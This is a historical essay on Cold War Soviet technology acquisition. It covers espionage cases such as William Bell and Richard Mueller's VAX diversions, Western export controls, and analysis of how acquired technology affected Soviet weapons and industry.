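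Academic exchanges were a slower way to obtain technology. The CIA reported in 1982 that in each of the previous two years, American reviewers had rejected over a third of about 50 proposals from Soviet candidates for one exchange programme because they would have given away too much technology. The agency also described an East European intelligence service that invited American professors to teach at its country's universities to pick out people to recruit. A defector from that service said it had recruited several, but often didn't need to because American scientists were so talkative.

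Soviet orders named more than 60 universities in the early 1980s, up from about 20 in the late 1970s. Most of these orders were for applied engineering rather than basic research. For example, collectors were to look for work on high-strength alloys at Carnegie-Mellon and MIT, and for work relevant to laser and particle-beam weapons at MIT, Denver and Princeton. About 2,000 non-tourist visitors from the Soviet bloc came to the United States each year, and universities that interested the VPK tended to receive more visitors with relevant backgrounds. But the analysts had little evidence that particular visitors had orders to collect for the military, and Soviet scientists had good reasons of their own to visit MIT.

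### An engineer at Hughes Aircraft

William Holden Bell was a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft in California. According to Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (1981), he had money problems before Polish intelligence recruited him. In 1977 he met a neighbour, Marian Zacharski, a Polish intelligence officer who was also the West Coast representative of the Polish American Machinery Corporation.

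Zacharski worked for a Polish-owned American company, which gave him a lawful reason to live in the United States and meet engineers. The CIA counted about 30 firms in the United States that belonged to the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary or Romania, and over 350 such firms in the non-communist world as a whole. An American-registered firm of this kind could buy and study controlled equipment without breaking the export rules, as long as it didn't send the equipment or the technical data abroad.

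Bell testified at Zacharski's trial that he photographed company documents from late 1978 until April 1981. He gave the film to Polish agents, sometimes at secret meetings in Europe. *Convicted Spy Gave Polish Agent Details of Stealth, B1 Bombers and F15*, a newspaper report on the CIA's 1982 findings, says he supplied more than 20 highly classified reports on future American weapons or their components. The CIA thought the information probably reached the Soviets. The white paper is more definite and says Bell's material advanced Soviet technology by about five years and saved tens of millions of rubles in research.

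Zacharski paid Bell $110,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Swaps 4 Spies for 25 Jailed in East Bloc* (1985), which was very cheap even if the Soviets saved only a fraction of the Pentagon's figure. In exchange for a lighter sentence, Bell confessed to one count of selling a secret document, and he became the main prosecution witness. UPI's *Polish Spy Sentenced To Life Term in Prison* (1981) reports that in December 1981 a judge sentenced Bell to eight years in prison and Zacharski to life. Zacharski served less than four years before the United States sent him and three other spies across the Glienicke Bridge from West Berlin in exchange for 25 prisoners from East German and Polish jails.

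Recruits outside the United States could also supply American secrets. The CIA described an employee of an American company's overseas subsidiary who, over five years in the 1970s, passed on almost $25 million worth of embargoed aerospace electronics, including missile navigation equipment. He also handed over tens of thousands of pages of technical papers before investigators caught him.

### Conferences and databases

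Soviet intelligence officers also attended scientific conferences that were open to anyone who registered. The VPK named some of these conferences in its orders and credited the KGB or the GRU with the results. The white paper lists seven conferences that Soviet evaluators found useful. The GRU covered three, including the most valuable, the International Radar Conference. Its papers helped Soviet engineers improve circuits for radar satellites and for aircraft radars that detect targets beyond the horizon. The KGB covered the other four, including one on integrated optics that helped with fibre-optic communications.

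Evaluators counted some of this conference material among the most significant acquisitions for military research, so part of the intelligence services' 90 percent share came from information that speakers had presented openly. The Soviets estimated that the conference material saved them about 100 man-years of work, compared with more than 1,000 for the documents they acquired on the radar of a single American fighter, the F-18.

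Collectors could get even more by ordering published reports. From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, documents from NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source for Soviet aerospace engineers. They covered the Space Shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and engines, as well as computer programs for analysing its design. The Commerce Department's National Technical Information Service, which distributed government research reports, held documents on the design and testing of the Sidewinder missile, the F-15 fighter and the B-52 bomber. The CIA reported in 1982 that the Soviets had recently bought tens of thousands of unclassified documents on subjects such as guided missiles and procedures for standardising weapons.

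Electronic databases made this work much faster. A collector could search the abstracts without knowing which report to ask for. American analysts worried that many harmless abstracts might together reveal something sensitive about American forces. They suggested screening database entries, or letting only American and allied contractors see them, but admitted that these measures could also slow American research.

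### Buying in bulk

American analysts thought that the second Soviet programme, which used trade diversion to equip production lines, was probably less tightly structured than the VPK's. The two programmes probably needed separate management because they did such different jobs. A design bureau could copy a memory tester from one example and its manuals, which an agent or a single purchase could provide. A factory might need dozens of furnaces, along with spare parts and someone to install them. The illegal bulk purchases were probably worth far more than everything the VPK's programme obtained, and they required large amounts of foreign currency, which officials monitored closely. Buying on this scale required traders, and the Ministry of Foreign Trade already had hundreds of trading organisations and firms around the world.

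The ministry ran the programme through an office called the Main Engineering and Technical Administration, or GITU. Its staff grew from about 12 in 1970 to about 70 in 1983, and a department under it employed more than 100 others. Intelligence officers held many of the posts, in separate KGB and GRU groups. The GRU seems to have taken part in more diversions than the KGB, though this may simply be because many of its officers had trade jobs as cover.

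Chip-making equipment was one of the main targets. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for every stage of chip production, from preparing silicon to testing finished circuits. They were equipping a series of new factory buildings for military microelectronics. The white paper gives examples of what they obtained illegally in two consecutive years in the early 1970s.

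| Equipment | Use | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal pullers | Grow the silicon crystals that manufacturers slice into wafers | 30 | 24 |
| Diffusion furnaces | Drive small amounts of other elements into the silicon | 99 | 64 |
| Mask aligners | Line up circuit patterns with the wafer | 10 | Not listed |
| Photorepeaters and pattern generators | Make the masks that carry the patterns | Not listed | 6 |
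| Epitaxial reactors | Grow thin crystal layers on the wafer | Not listed | 3 |
| Circuit testers | Check finished chips | 3 | 1 |

The figure of 2,500 includes some equipment that Western governments did not control, so it overstates the amount of smuggling. According to the CIA, the Soviets bought large quantities of microelectronics technology legally and used illegal means to get what they couldn't buy. Traders also shipped ordinary chips to the Soviet bloc, perhaps as many as 100 million a year.

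Most of the illegal trade went through private businessmen whom American analysts called diverters. Some volunteered, and Soviet trade officials spotted others. The Soviets checked a candidate's contacts and his ability to deliver, then usually agreed the contract in Moscow or somewhere else that Western police could not easily watch. The diverter set up front companies, found and bought the equipment, and arranged the shipping. Sometimes he also installed and serviced the equipment. The Soviets usually paid him a fixed fee or a percentage of the price through a letter of credit.

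This arrangement carried little risk for the Soviets because the diverter took most of the visible steps himself. He didn't need to know whether his customer was a trade official or an intelligence officer, and unlike an agent, he wasn't subject to an intelligence service's discipline. American analysts therefore thought that customs and police work might stop diverters more effectively than counter-intelligence. They had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries involved in diversions, and suspected that many more had gone undetected, some because they closed after only a few deals. Weiss recalls a dummy company that Line X set up to obtain a single embargoed computer. American officials intercepted the container and filled it with sandbags and a rude note.

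### Richard Mueller and the VAX computers

The best-known diverter was Richard Mueller, a West German businessman who had worked for the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s. By 1978 he was dealing almost exclusively with Soviet trade officials, some of whom were intelligence officers. At one point he had more than 75 firms in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

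The American government put Mueller on a list of forbidden customers in 1981, but he kept buying. According to Time, Deutsche Integrated Time, a firm he controlled, bought two VAX 11-780 computers from the West German subsidiary of the American manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation. The computers were general-purpose machines, but the Soviets valued them for designing chips.

In late 1983 Mueller tried to send seven large VAX computers to the Soviet Union. His front firms in South Africa and West Germany bought the equipment in the United States, and some of it travelled through South Africa and Scandinavia. One day before the Swedish container ship *Elgaren* was due in Hamburg, American officials told the West Germans that it was carrying contraband for the Soviets. The ship was stopping for only seven hours. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* describes how a judge refused a search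 warrant for lack of evidence and an appeals panel overruled him as the ship's departure approached.

Swedish police and customs officers stopped more of the equipment in the port of Helsingborg. The Press's *Computer probe* (1983) reports that they had four crates under surveillance, and that South Africa and the United States were investigating separately. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983), the equipment was an hour from leaving for the Soviet Union. The newspaper described it as a complete missile guidance system, which exaggerated what a VAX could do.

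The National Academies panel reported in 1987 that some of the equipment had reached the Soviet Union despite the seizures, and that Mueller was still at large. The Pentagon acquired the computers seized in West Germany and traded them to the US Air Force for an old IBM machine, which it used to track export licences. Tech Monitor, citing the New York Times, reports that a sign in the new computer centre dedicated it "to the KGB, which funded this project".

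The *Elgaren* search depended on a tip-off, and the panel thought customs officers had little chance of finding diverted goods without one. There were few inspectors for the volume of trade, and recognising a mislabelled computer took technical skill. Customs officers were also reluctant to open sealed shipments in the duty-free zones of ports without strong evidence. In July 1986 American officials uncovered another diversion worth tens of millions of dollars, in which equipment went through Belgium to a Turkish buyer in Austria. Investigators believed it was bound for the Soviet Union, and reported that some components had arrived there before the seizure.

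## Whether the Soviets went after what the West withheld

Nearly all the goods that Richard Mueller was notorious for smuggling were under embargo. He used 75 firms in six countries, which would have been unnecessary for goods freely on sale. Smuggling cases therefore make the Soviet effort look more concentrated on forbidden goods than it was. Better evidence comes from figures that cover everything the Soviets collected, and from the few occasions when Western governments changed what the Soviets were allowed to buy.

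At least three things could explain why the Soviets collected so much technology that the West refused to sell. One is that the refusal created the demand, either by showing Soviet officials that an item mattered or by leaving them short of something they had planned to buy. If so, we would expect the Soviets to have had little interest in freely available technology, and to have requested an item more often after the West restricted it.

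Alternatively, the West's technological lead may have created the demand, and its refusal to sell may have affected only how the Soviets tried to meet it. In that case, Soviet engineers should have wanted an item as much before a restriction as after it, and only the suppliers and collectors should have changed.

Western control lists and Soviet collection lists may also have matched because both sides were picking out whatever had military value. An American official might block a component because it would make Soviet missiles more accurate, and a Soviet designer might ask for it for the same reason, without either influencing the other. The Western lead could still be part of the explanation, since Soviet designers had most reason to ask for things that were both useful in weapons and better than their own.

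### The 76 percent figure

The best statistical evidence for a link between Western controls and Soviet collection comes from a 1985 white paper by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It covers the documents and hardware that Soviet evaluators judged most significant for military research during the 1976–80 plan and the first years of the next one. It estimates that Western governments had probably classified, embargoed, export-controlled or otherwise restricted about 76 percent of these acquisitions.

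That number means little without knowing what share of everything the Soviets acquired was controlled. The white paper doesn't give that share, but its figures allow an estimate for documents. The Soviets acquired roughly 100,000 documents a year, about 10 percent of them classified. Between a tenth and a fifth of the rest were under company, export or other government controls.

| Share of all documents | Low estimate | High estimate |
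|---|---|---|
| Classified | 10% | 10% |
| Unclassified but under some control | 9% | 18% |
| Total under control | 19% | 28% |
| 76 percent divided by the total | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Controlled items were therefore about 2.7 to 4 times as common among the most significant acquisitions as among documents in general. On the same assumptions, a controlled item was about 8 to 14 times as likely as an uncontrolled one to be in the top group.

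The comparison is rough, partly because the 10 to 20 percent includes papers that only a company was keeping secret, while the 76 percent refers to government controls. If all the unclassified papers in the first group were company secrets, only 10 percent of documents were under government control, and the ratio rises to 7.6.

Counting hardware, by contrast, narrows the difference, because the 76 percent includes hardware and the estimate for documents doesn't. The Soviets acquired 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year, and in the late 1970s about 700 of these were embargoed dual-use products that they wanted to copy. Nobody has published the number of weapons and other purely military items, which Western governments presumably controlled as well. Even if every piece of hardware was controlled, the controlled share of everything the Soviets acquired would rise only to between 24 and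 35 percent, because there were so many more documents. The top group's 76 percent would still be 2.2 to 3.2 times as high. So a larger share of the top group was controlled on any reasonable assumption, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

Western governments extended their control lists in the early 1980s, and the analysts don't explain whether they classed an item by the rules in force when the Soviets got it or by those of 1985. Using the later rules would inflate the 76 percent.

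The biggest difficulty is that Soviet evaluators rated how much an item had helped after an institute tried to use it, which is poor evidence of how badly anyone had wanted it beforehand. A ministry might have wanted a hundred items equally and found that the secret ones helped most. A proper test of whether withholding raised demand would need the share of the VPK's requests that concerned controlled items, which the white paper doesn't give.

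Western governments were also trying to control whatever would help the Soviet military most. If they did this at all competently, a high share of the most useful acquisitions would be under control even if no Soviet official had ever considered the restrictions. The 76 percent could be read as a rough measure of how well Western governments identified the technology that turned out to be most valuable.

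### Silicon before and after 1980

Electronics-grade silicon, the purified raw material for chips, comes closest to a clean test. Before 1980 it was free of export controls, and the Soviets bought hundreds of tons, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. The white paper reports that after Western governments restricted its sale, the Soviets kept acquiring it through diversions around the world.

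The open purchases show that the demand existed before the restriction. Soviet chip factories needed silicon in 1979 and still needed it in 1981, but they got it in a different way and probably paid a different price. The Pentagon gave no tonnage for the later period, and the restriction may well have reduced the amount that got through.

Soviet officials also wanted to make more silicon at home. In the early 1980s the CIA reported that they were seeking Western help to build two or three plants that would more than double Soviet capacity. It isn't clear that the restriction prompted this, because the CIA attributed the plan to the expected growth of Soviet chip production. Pentagon analysts expected future smuggling to concentrate on the purest silicon, because Soviet factories would need it to make denser chips.

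### Computers and the decision of 1974

The evidence on computers is less clear. In late 1973 Nixon asked his Council on International Economic Policy which computers and computer-manufacturing technology the United States could prudently sell to communist countries. Weiss led the study group, which assumed that the Soviets, short of foreign currency, would spend it on the most powerful machines available. Those were also the most dangerous to sell, because governments used them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. The group concluded that the export market was small and the risk from selling powerful machines was great. It recommended moderately raising the power limit for exported computers, restricting sales of the underlying technology, and banning exports of the largest computers.

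Nixon approved these recommendations on 14 March 1974 in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974). Its first decision concerned the power of the computers that firms could export under an existing "easy access" procedure. The memorandum went to, among others, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, and the director of the National Security Agency, which broke codes. This list fits Weiss's account of what worried the group.

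Weiss, who ran the study behind the decision, thinks the decision pushed the Soviets towards espionage. In his view it eliminated the West as an open source, so Soviet engineers had to create their own designs and Line X had to supply what they could not develop. This is the most direct claim by anyone involved that a particular Western refusal led to Soviet spying.

The dates don't favour the idea that Nixon's memorandum prompted the Soviets to go after this technology. The Soviet leadership had already enlarged its technical espionage and set up Directorate T in 1970, a step Weiss himself attributes to the Soviet lag in technology. The Soviets and East Europeans had also been developing the Ryad computers, modelled on IBM's 360 and 370 series, since 1969, according to a CIA paper of April 1982. That paper makes up much of the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National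 Security Issues* (1982), a packet of background reading for Congress. The radio ministry's order for IBM documentation in the mid-1970s was therefore part of a programme that was at least four years old when Nixon signed the memorandum.

The memorandum also withheld less than Weiss's description suggests. It loosened the rules for moderately powerful machines, and the largest ones had already needed a special exception from COCOM. But it ended any Soviet hope that détente would bring supercomputers onto the open market.

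Smaller computers are more revealing, because the Soviets could buy many of them legally. The CIA counted more than 3,000 minicomputers that the Soviet Union and its allies had bought this way since the early 1970s, some of which went to organisations doing military work. Over the same period, their engineers developed minicomputers that were direct copies of Western models. Being able to buy a machine evidently did not stop them from wanting to copy it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they collected designs because the West refused to sell.

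The West's lead and the machines' military value are enough to explain Soviet interest in the largest computers. The CIA expected the American Cray-1 to be a prime target in the 1980s because the Soviets lagged far behind in computers of that class, which would greatly improve their weapons design and simulation. Weiss's group gave similar reasons for keeping such machines out of Soviet hands. Line X never obtained a supercomputer design.

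Chip-making equipment doesn't allow a useful comparison of Soviet collection before and after the West began withholding it. In a memorandum apparently from the early 1970s, later published by the State Department, American officials discussed whether to endorse French and British sales of this equipment to communist countries. They wrote that they had "always discouraged" American firms from promoting such sales, and thought it might be better to risk the French and British going ahead in violation of COCOM than to approve the sales.

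In March 1972 Nixon issued a decision on sales of integrated-circuit technology to communist countries, and officials studied the whole COCOM system in response. U. Alexis Johnson, who signed the covering memorandum, asked how far the controls slowed communist military progress and whether this justified the diplomatic and commercial harm they did. In June 1973, according to the State Department's summary, Nixon upheld the use of COCOM for strategically sensitive goods. The American restrictions were therefore in place throughout the years when the Soviets smuggled crystal pullers and diffusion furnaces by the dozen. All three explanations predict this, so the case can't help us choose between them.

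### The embargo after Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter imposed a partial ban on technology sales after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and Ronald Reagan tightened it after the military crackdown in Poland two years later. These measures affected many goods at once. American intelligence analysts later concluded that the Soviets had made more use of the East European services since the embargo began.

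Law enforcement officials gave Walter Taylor of the *Baltimore Sun* a similar account early in 1982, in articles that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. They believed that Moscow had turned increasingly to clandestine methods since Carter and Reagan banned over-the-counter sales, and that the latest sanctions would make the KGB and GRU try harder. In its paper that April, the CIA also predicted that the Soviets would depend even more on intelligence and other illegal means, because of tighter limits on Soviet scientific visitors and a serious shortage of hard currency.

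These claims deserve some scepticism, because the FBI and the Justice Department were running a publicity campaign about espionage at the time, including radio and television spots. Taylor's main example was also a poor one. His first article centred on William Bell, a Hughes Aircraft engineer who had begun photographing documents for Polish intelligence in late 1978, more than a year before the embargo. The white paper dates the major role of the East European services in the VPK's programme to the mid-to-late 1970s, so the embargo did not start their work, though it probably increased it.

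If the embargo created new demand, the VPK's list should have grown faster after 1980. The white paper gives only a single growth rate, about 15 percent a year, so it can't show whether this happened. It also reports that collectors filled about 50 percent more requirements a year in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s. A list growing steadily by 15 percent a year would have lengthened by about the same proportion, so the collectors seem to have kept filling roughly the same share of requirements despite the embargo.

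Refusals did not always lead to spying either. When the United States embargoed equipment for oceanographic survey ships that the Soviets were buying abroad, the ships carried equipment from other Western countries instead. The Soviets must often have been able to buy elsewhere in this way. Thane Gustafson of the Rand Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, calculated that American exports of advanced machinery to the Soviet Union were only about a tenth of those from West Germany, France and Japan together. Where those countries would sell, an American refusal mainly changed the supplier.

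The Soviets could also respond by developing the technology themselves. Robert Schmidt, vice chairman of the computer manufacturer Control Data, complained to Taylor that Reagan's policy would only spur them to do this, and that American companies would lose valuable markets. He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But Weiss had also expected Soviet engineers to start designing their own computers after 1974, although he thought they would need Line X's help.

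### What the Soviets collected that nobody withheld

By the same estimates that gave the 19 to 28 percent, 72 to 81 percent of the documents the Soviets acquired, or 72,000 to 81,000 a year, were under no control of any kind. If withholding created demand, it is odd that the Soviets put so much effort into collecting material that was openly available.

The number of open documents the Soviets collected is limited evidence of how much they wanted them, because open documents are cheap. A collector who can order a thousand reports for the price of one stolen blueprint will order them without caring much about any of them. Some of the unclassified papers had also once been secret, until they were automatically declassified.

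The open scientific conferences are stronger evidence, because the VPK named them in advance and Soviet evaluators gave some of the results their top rating.

The Space Shuttle is the best example of open and covert collection serving the same purpose. NASA's published reports saved years of research and testing on the very similar Soviet vehicle. The VPK still approved money for documents on the orbiter's control system, and the KGB obtained papers on the shuttle's heat shielding. The Soviets wanted a shuttle, so they took whatever NASA published and paid for at least some of the rest. It is hard to see how American secrecy could have created this demand when the Soviets were already making such heavy use of published reports.

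The Soviet Union also bought militarily valuable hardware in which the West had a lead, because the United States was willing to sell it. Missile guidance depends on gyroscopes and similar instruments, which need very small, precise bearings. In the 1970s the Soviets legally bought American grinding machines that could make such bearings in quantity, and these machines helped to make their missiles more accurate. The CIA's 1982 paper notes that several other countries sold similar, slower machines, and that a few of these would have been enough for the missile designers. Soviet machines could probably have done the job too, but over a longer period and with an abnormally high number of rejects.

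The same paper describes Soviet interest in technology that governments had not yet thought to restrict. The Soviets regularly attended high-technology trade shows and tried to visit Western firms, particularly small and medium-sized ones developing something new. CIA analysts thought these apparent efforts to promote trade often hid attempts to get new know-how before anyone had identified its military uses and restricted it. The analysts offered no evidence that the timing was deliberate, and Soviet engineers would naturally be interested in new technology anyway, but in either case the interest came before the restriction.

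From the early 1970s the KGB and its allies also increasingly collected civilian technology, including automobile, energy and chemical technology and even consumer electronics. Commercial companies were easier to penetrate than defence contractors because their security was much weaker. Governments didn't restrict much of this technology, but companies often kept it secret, since few firms give away their production methods. So some of the espionage against uncontrolled technology was still aimed at things their owners wouldn't share.

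### Tanks

Armour is evidence against the idea that Soviet collection simply followed the Western lead, because the Pentagon's ratings showed no Western lead in armour. Yet the ministry that made tanks saved more research money through Western technology in 1976–80 than any other ministry. In the early 1980s it and the electronics ministry accounted for more than half of the military research projects that benefited from that technology. The white paper lists the T-64, T-72 and T-80 tanks and their 125-millimetre gun among the weapons that had gained or would gain from Western products and documents. It concludes that the Soviets were using Western technology to improve a capability in which they were already level or ahead.

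These figures exaggerate the importance of tanks. The ministry also made electro-optical equipment, such as night sights, laser rangefinders and cameras for reconnaissance satellites. The CIA thought the Soviets probably lacked electro-optical technology, so many of the savings may have come from that equipment. The ministry also ranked only eighth of the twelve in the number of requirements that collectors filled for it.

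Even so, the Soviets had reasons to collect in fields where they weren't behind. The GRU obtained support equipment for the American TOW anti-tank missile, and Soviet engineers used it to develop a countermeasure. Tank designers want to know how enemy missiles work, however good their own tanks are. CIA analysts also thought the Soviets probably used Western technology in battlefield weapons more often to speed up a project or improve on a Western design than to fill a gap.

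The Soviets therefore had reason to collect Western technology even without a general Western lead, as long as one Western component was better than its Soviet equivalent or copying a competent Western design was quicker than starting from scratch. The compulsory comparisons with Western technology must have produced such findings constantly.

### Control lists and shopping lists

In its 1982 paper, the CIA listed the fields that Soviet and East European visitors came to study or discuss, and noted that many were on the Militarily Critical Technologies List, an American government catalogue that the Reagan administration wanted to expand. Candidates for academic exchanges nearly always proposed research with direct military applications in areas where the Soviet Union was deficient.

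This is only weak evidence that both sides were choosing by military value. The CIA's table of visitors' interests includes entries as broad as "programming", "robots" and "optics", and any catalogue of advanced technology would cover most of them. Many scientists without military connections would have had the same interests.

Western officials also learned from the Soviet list. The white paper recommends that Western governments study Soviet military needs and revise their export controls accordingly. By 1985 these governments had already added selected items to the COCOM list. Some of the overlap in the 1980s therefore exists because the West was controlling things it knew the Soviets wanted, so demand led to the restriction rather than the reverse.

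A control list could conceivably influence what a foreign collector seeks, because it shows which technologies a government considers valuable. That would be a real drawback of publishing one, but what is known of the Soviet system suggests the drawback would have been small. The radio ministry, for instance, could already ask for IBM computers by model number. A control list would have given it a category of computers and a performance limit, which was much less than it already knew.

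A Western list of controlled exports might have been more useful to officials without technical training, for example in choosing between two requests that looked equally good. None of the three requirements in the white paper mentions such a list, but three is a tiny sample out of thousands. A list would also have been little help in finding classified papers at a firm like Hughes Aircraft, and the 1987 National Academies panel considered espionage of that kind the most serious loss.

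### What set the priority and what set the route

The VPK's priority codes are the most direct evidence of why Soviet officials wanted an item, but only two are public. The codes on the orders for the cruise missile memory and the Xincom tester both describe what Soviet industry would gain. Neither mentions how hard the West had made the item to get.

Western restrictions mattered at the next step, when Soviet officials chose who would collect an item. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense for international security policy, told the *Baltimore Sun* that the Soviets turned to illegal acquisition when they had failed to get what they wanted openly. This matches the CIA's account of how the State Committee for Science and Technology worked. In both accounts, the Soviets wanted the item before they knew whether the West would refuse it.

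Besides Western restrictions, a shortage of hard currency influenced how the Soviets acquired technology, since stealing a technology or reading about it used very little of that currency. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment made this point in 1979 about methods that included student visits, published data, taking apart single machines, and clandestine activity. The Soviets therefore had a reason to copy or steal even some things they could have bought.

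Collectors also had their own priorities. A former Soviet intelligence officer told the Americans that KGB offices in important West European countries gave technology the highest priority. According to the account reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, this was partly because American and other Western technology was relatively easy to get there, and partly because the services were winning praise for getting it. Easy access made technology a more attractive target for these officers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were drawn mainly to what the West withheld.

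Withholding could still have changed what the Soviets asked for. A ministry that couldn't buy a machine might have asked for its blueprints instead, and one that couldn't count on buying silicon might have asked for a silicon plant. The published material is too limited to show how often this happened. The Soviets also sometimes wanted the designs of products they could buy, as the copied minicomputers show.

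Withholding also affected how long orders stayed on the VPK's list. Items that were easy to get would tend to drop off quickly, while well-protected ones came back year after year. Anyone who studied the unfilled requirements, as Western officials could after 1981, would therefore find many things that the West was withholding, even if the ministries had ignored Western controls when they wrote their requests.

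## What the acquired technology did for Soviet industry

Each year Soviet military researchers used roughly 20,000 of the documents and 3,000 to 5,000 of the machines and samples that collectors sent home. The effect on Soviet industry is harder to establish than how the Soviets got the technology. The officials who recorded the benefits worked for the ministries that had asked for the items, and American analysts took most of their figures from those records. The best independent evidence is about East Germany. Two economists compared the files of its secret service with the productivity of whole industries.

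### From the Technical Centre to the factory

Once the Technical Centre in Moscow had passed an item to a ministry, an institute or design bureau decided what to do with it. The 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense ranks the results in four groups by importance. In about a hundred projects a year, the material changed how engineers approached a weapon or improved how factories made it. It prompted several hundred new projects on subjects Soviet institutes had not been considering. It raised the technical level of several thousand more and let engineers shorten or skip stages in over a thousand.

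Together these make up the white paper's best-known claim, that Western technology helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s, up from over 4,000 in the late 1970s. American analysts thought this was virtually every Soviet military research project. But the help could be very small. If the institutes had divided the material they used equally, each project would have received about four documents and at most one piece of hardware a year. Western technology set the direction of only the redirected and new projects, perhaps a tenth of the total.

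Some documents were useful even if nobody copied anything from them. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1984 that evidence of a successful Western system helped Soviet engineers get new ideas past reluctant officials. Detailed test reports let the engineers skip some of their own testing and avoid exploring alternative designs. When NASA released data on surface heating during the Space Shuttle's second and third flights, the agency estimated that the data could save the Soviets the equivalent of $750 million in research.

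Soviet engineers could use acquired hardware directly or copy it. For example, the Ministry of Foreign Trade obtained a complete set of equipment for making printed circuit boards, and engineers copied it for production lines serving the missile, armour and radar industries. Pentagon analysts thought equipment was generally of more immediate value to the Soviets than technical know-how, and that a Western firm could do lasting damage by selling a machine, even without teaching the buyer anything.

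Copying a product also required materials that Soviet industry could supply. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984), a study of legally imported civilian technology, describes a Moscow institute that spent several years in the late 1970s trying to copy American submersible pumps for oil wells. Its engineers took several pumps apart, but Soviet officials would not give them the materials that made the originals durable. The state reserved nickel and other strategic metals mainly for defence, and the engineers were amazed that American pump makers could simply buy them.

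### Five years saved on a radar

In the white paper's most striking example, the Soviet aviation and radar industries estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved them some five years of development and about 35 million rubles. They were designing radars that would let a new generation of fighters find and shoot down aircraft flying below them. A radar pointing downwards needs fast computation to separate the weak echo of a moving target from the much stronger echo of the ground. The Soviets credited the American documents with component design methods and algorithms for the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into its frequencies. They also took techniques for mapping terrain and sharpening the radar's resolution.

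The Soviets did not try to build an F-18, but the papers on it, along with others on the F-14, prompted two long-term projects to design a new radar-guided missile from scratch. The papers also helped engineers specify equipment to counter the radars of both American fighters.

The saving was large for the industry. The aviation ministry credited espionage with saving it 48.6 million rubles in all of 1979, although it shared the F-18 gains with the radar ministry. The white paper doesn't name the source of the F-18 documents. William Bell is an obvious candidate, because he worked for Hughes Aircraft, which made the F-18's radar, and the analysts credited his material with the same gain of about five years. But they listed the KGB and GRU as collectors of the documents, and Bell spied for Poland, so the match may be a coincidence.

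The Soviets recorded savings of 1.4 billion rubles in research costs across all industries from 1976 to 1980. The annual figure doubled over that period to about 400 million rubles, which is consistent with the total, since a steady rise from 200 to 400 million would add up to 1.5 billion. The totals are conservative because evaluators counted each saving only in the year they received the item. For instance, Western fibreglass technology for submarine air tanks saved 20 million rubles a year but was counted once. However, each saving depended on an estimate of what the project would have cost without the acquired technology, and only the ministries were in a position to make that estimate.

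### Why weapons did not arrive sooner

The Pentagon's analysts found that Western technology could cut up to two years from the research on a weapon if the project was well advanced, and up to five if it was at an early stage. Yet they also found that the basic time the Soviets took to field an advanced weapon had stayed about the same. The most likely explanation is that Soviet designers used the time they saved to attempt more difficult weapons. They had traditionally favoured simple designs, which factories could make with plenty of labour and soldiers could maintain with little training. Constant comparison with Western equipment was probably pushing them towards more complex designs, and factories were slower to adapt than the designers.

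The planning system also delayed new technology. In 1984 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets routinely took five to ten years to put a critical technology they had acquired into a weapon. Soviet designers chose proven components early in a project, and the leadership then froze the design at that level of technology. Leaders were unlikely to approve a weapon whose success depended on something the collectors had yet to obtain. Important technology that arrived after the freeze usually had to wait for the next improved version of the weapon. The analysts had also seen a few cases that took only two or three years.

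On the usual timetable, a critical component that Line X obtained in 1980 would have reached Soviet forces between 1985 and 1990. Much of what Line X had gathered before Vetrov exposed it was therefore still being incorporated into weapons when he died.

Civilian industry took even longer to put Western technology to use, although it bought the technology openly. The CIA's 1984 study found that the average project took two to seven years from the first expression of interest to operation in a factory. The study also gives detailed figures for the chemical industry, taken from Western surveys.

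| Stage in the chemical industry | Soviet Union (years) | West (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and negotiations | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| End of negotiations to first production | 5.2 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Total for bought technology | 6.7 | 3.1 to 3.8 |
| Domestic development, to normal capacity | 15.0 | Not given |

Buying a plant was therefore much quicker than developing one at home, even allowing for the 15 years for domestic development being measured to full capacity and the 6.7 for a purchased plant only to first production. But the Soviets seldom began work on their own version of a machine until the imported one was running. They rarely spread the technology through the civilian economy, and when they did, it was sometimes already obsolete.

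One reason was that an import order might need as many as 18 signatures. Another was that managers earned their bonuses by meeting output targets, so they disliked stopping production to install something new. Capital also cost them almost nothing, which gave them little reason to hurry. In 1979, Soviet inspectors checked 45 petrochemical complexes and found equipment awaiting installation and lying unprotected at 24 of them. The defence industries avoided some of these problems because the leadership gave them priority, so they were the part of the Soviet economy best able to use the American documents that weapons designers received.

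### Copied chips and computers

American analysts could trace most Soviet integrated circuits to a Western original. Their favourite example was the KR580IK80A, a modified copy of the Intel 8080A, an early microprocessor. Its part number included the equivalent of Intel's, apparently to avoid confusion. Soviet engineers also directly copied Texas Instruments' 5400 and 7400 series, families of simple logic chips that could be combined to build many kinds of digital equipment. Soviet missiles and other weapons had used these copies since the mid-1970s.

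Engineers copying a chip of this period could open the package, photograph the circuit layer by layer and trace the pattern. But they could learn much less from the finished chip about the processing steps, such as how long the silicon spent in a furnace and at what temperature. The Soviets therefore needed Western manufacturing equipment as well as samples, which is why smugglers shipped diffusion furnaces and crystal pullers east by the dozen.

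Soviet engineers modelled their Ryad computers on the IBM 360 and 370, copying the architecture, which is the set of instructions and functions that a programmer works with. Computers with the same architecture can run the same programs even if their circuits differ, so Ryad users could in principle run the programs that IBM and its customers had already written. For this reason, American intelligence analysts thought in 1984 that software offered the Soviets their best chance of rapid progress in computing.

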